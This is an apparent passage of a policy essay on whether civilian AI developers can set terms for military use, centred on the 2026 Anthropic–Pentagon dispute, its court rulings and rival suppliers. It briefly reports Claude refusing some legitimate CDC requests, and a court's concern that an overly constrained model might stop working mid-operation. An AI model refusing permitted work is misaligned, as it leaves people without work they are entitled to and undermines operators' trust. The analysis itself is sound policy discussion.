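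The military programme could also be closer behind than the civilian developers think. If they plan for a six-month lead and the real one is three months, a six-month delay leaves them three months behind. A secret programme run by their own government could start level with them if it had access to their newest models, and could overtake them while they waited if it had enough chips to continue training. The lead would then pass from companies to their own country's armed forces.

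A long pause that nobody can interrupt is much riskier than a series of short ones. After each pause of two or three months, developers and governments could review chip purchases, new data centres and what rival systems can do, and decide whether to risk another. They would then risk only two or three months of their lead at a time, provided that signs of a hidden programme appear before the lead is gone.

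## Whether civilian developers can set terms for military use

A careful developer that cannot slow a military programme may still be able to influence it by attaching conditions to the AI it sells to armed forces. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US government to two such conditions. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by blacklisting the company and moving to other suppliers.

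### What a supplier can still control

What a condition is worth depends largely on who runs the model:

| Arrangement | Can the supplier see how the customer uses the model? | Can it stop a use? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Usually | Yes, by blocking requests or closing accounts | Train the model to refuse, set contract terms |
| A copy on a classified network | No | Only through refusals trained in beforehand | Set contract terms, withhold the next version |
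| Open weights | No | No, since users can remove trained refusals | Set licence terms, withhold the next version |

With hosted access, the developer can screen the customer's requests, and the model itself may refuse some. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The Northern District of California's order of 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes the episode.

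Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work that run on partners' platforms. Nobody in the California case disputed that Anthropic cannot read the department's requests, or change or shut down a model once it is deployed. A monitor scores each request for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore relies on the department to keep its promise to follow the company's rules on military use, and would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

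Anthropic does control future Claude models. A Claude model can't be updated like ordinary software, so each improvement requires training a new model to replace the old one. Anthropic decides what the new model will refuse, although the department and its cloud providers test it before approving it. This influence grows when AI improves quickly, because a customer that keeps its old model soon falls behind.

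Developers of open models have even less control. They can set licence terms but cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, as Meta found with Llama.

Armed forces have good reasons to run a model on their own isolated computers for their most secret work, so a supplier is likely to have the least control over some of the uses that worry it most.

### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The department did not at first treat these limits as a security risk, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

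In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

In his emails to the department, Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

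The department said publicly that it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to letting a supplier write the restrictions, even though they would have had little practical effect if Parnell's account was accurate.

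The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to that use.

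According to sworn testimony quoted in the LessWrong essay *anthropic vs dow 6 the court rules*, Anthropic offered a clause stating that its licence gave it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The clause would have answered the general complaint. But if officers did have to telephone the company for an exception, Anthropic would have had something close to a veto in those cases.

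### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Alternatively, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. In his public statement he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

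The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The day after, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed.

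On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. In mid-July the Air Force sent contractors a letter telling them to take the products out of their weapons and control software by the same date. About a month later the Air Force told them to ignore the letter for now.

Other parts of the government were meanwhile starting to work more closely with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House staff. According to news reports cited in the California order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a risk, started using Mythos that month.

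### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". For the next few months, one designation was blocked and the other was in force, which may partly explain the Air Force's change of mind.

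Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, without giving it a fair hearing. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once it was clear that the company had no such access, the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin set aside the designation, the order to contractors and the ban across federal agencies, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

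On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a broader law about the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but thought the law could apply without bad intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point that Claude has no remote "kill switch" by saying that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour in each new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of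 Anthropic* (2026), the majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced the company would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

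Lin's evidence about motive is strong, because a government that fears sabotage does not usually threaten to compel the suspected company's services, negotiate a new contract with it or adopt its newest model. The evidence is weaker against the appeals court's narrower concern, since an honest supplier might still train a future model to refuse a lawful order. But every company that trains its models to refuse some requests creates some of that risk, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

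### Where things stand

In September, the Defense Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Spanish news site Qué! reported that the department withdrew Claude more than a month after its own deadline (*El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026). It is unclear whether the withdrawal extended to the NSA's use of Mythos.

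On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

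The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. A rehearing is still uncertain, because courts turn down most such requests. Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's order stops it from banning all business between its contractors and Anthropic.

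The government still benefits from the company's work, including the cryptographic discoveries behind the NSA's December warning.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly obtained as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what the agreement achieves. It does suggest that OpenAI asked for some protection and that the department accepted a form of it.

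The terms Google and xAI accepted are less clear. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so companies that signed afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use", though some may have negotiated technical safeguards as well.

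Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors in 2024. The wording of any later contract matters less in Meta's case, because an agency that already has the weights can run them without Meta's help.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' readiness to step in, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

Anthropic's refusal seems mainly to have changed who supplied the armed forces. In the nearly eight months between Trump's order and the reports of Claude's withdrawal, the department had to test, approve and install other models. These may have been somewhat worse, since Anthropic's models were among the best available. But no public evidence shows that the refusal prevented a particular operation or made the department unable to pursue either prohibited use. The refusal may also have made officials more cautious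 about uses that had become controversial, though that effect would be less visible.

### Why good substitutes weaken a supplier

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Anthropic's position was weak. Suppose the department loses 5 units of value a year under a restriction. If it switches supplier, it loses 6 units once, plus 2 units a year because the best substitute is worth less. Over one year, the department loses 5 units by accepting the restriction and 8 by switching, so it should accept. Over three years, it loses 15 by accepting and 12 by switching, so it should switch. The losses are equal at two years.

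If a rival catches up with an equally good substitute, the department gains by switching after about 14 months. If the substitute is worth at least 5 units a year less, switching never pays off. The difficulty of replacing a model therefore protects a supplier only temporarily, and the supplier needs a lasting lead in quality to keep its bargaining power.

Close rivals or good open models remove that lead. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all insisted on the same two restrictions, the department could use open-weight models instead. It would then accept the companies' terms only if their models were enough better than the open ones to justify doing so. The companies might also need an exemption from competition law to agree on common terms.

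A large lead does not guarantee that a company can set terms, because a government may try to take control of a supplier it cannot replace. Hegseth's second threat, to use the Defense Production Act, makes sense only against such a supplier. An irreplaceable company might still do better than one the government can easily drop, because a government that compels an unwilling supplier needs the company's engineers to cooperate on every new version.

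The department also had leverage through its other suppliers. Its agreement with Anthropic was small compared with the company's spending on compute, but the ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. A developer that could easily afford to lose the military as a customer might still be unable to afford losing the military's contractors too.

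### Who should decide

Many people think Anthropic should never have tried to set such terms. Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that stays in a critical military system while keeping control over the system's lawful uses. He argues that commanders then cannot be sure the system will work.

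The argument from democracy is broader. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but nobody elected Amodei. Although his two restrictions may be popular, another company's owner could forbid the use of its AI to defend a particular ally. As armed forces come to depend on a few models, letting the makers set conditions could give them a lot of influence over foreign policy.

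Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell a product for a particular use is an ordinary commercial choice. The government remains free to buy elsewhere, and Lin's order protects that freedom. A developer also knows more than its customers about where its model fails, so a limit based on reliability is more like an engineer's warning than a foreign policy decision. This defence is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic was also judging what the law should allow.

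Requiring use to be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when the law is out of date or the executive interprets it in secret. But that is mainly a reason for Congress to act, since a supplier's terms can draw attention to the gap in the law but cannot fill it. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind the department whichever model it used, including one it trained itself, so it would not depend on any company's bargaining power. If the department really wants neither of these uses, such a law should interfere little with its plans.

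### Chinese companies

An American law would not bind China's army, and Chinese companies probably have less freedom than American ones to refuse military work. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. It does not oblige every company to accept every military contract, and a company might avoid one quietly by claiming a shortage of staff or chips. But as far as outsiders know, no Chinese AI developer has publicly disputed terms with the army or sued it, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

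A refusal would also achieve little, because army units and their contractors can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models without asking. A developer that objected could withhold only its engineers' help and its unreleased models, and Beijing seems most determined to keep access to those.
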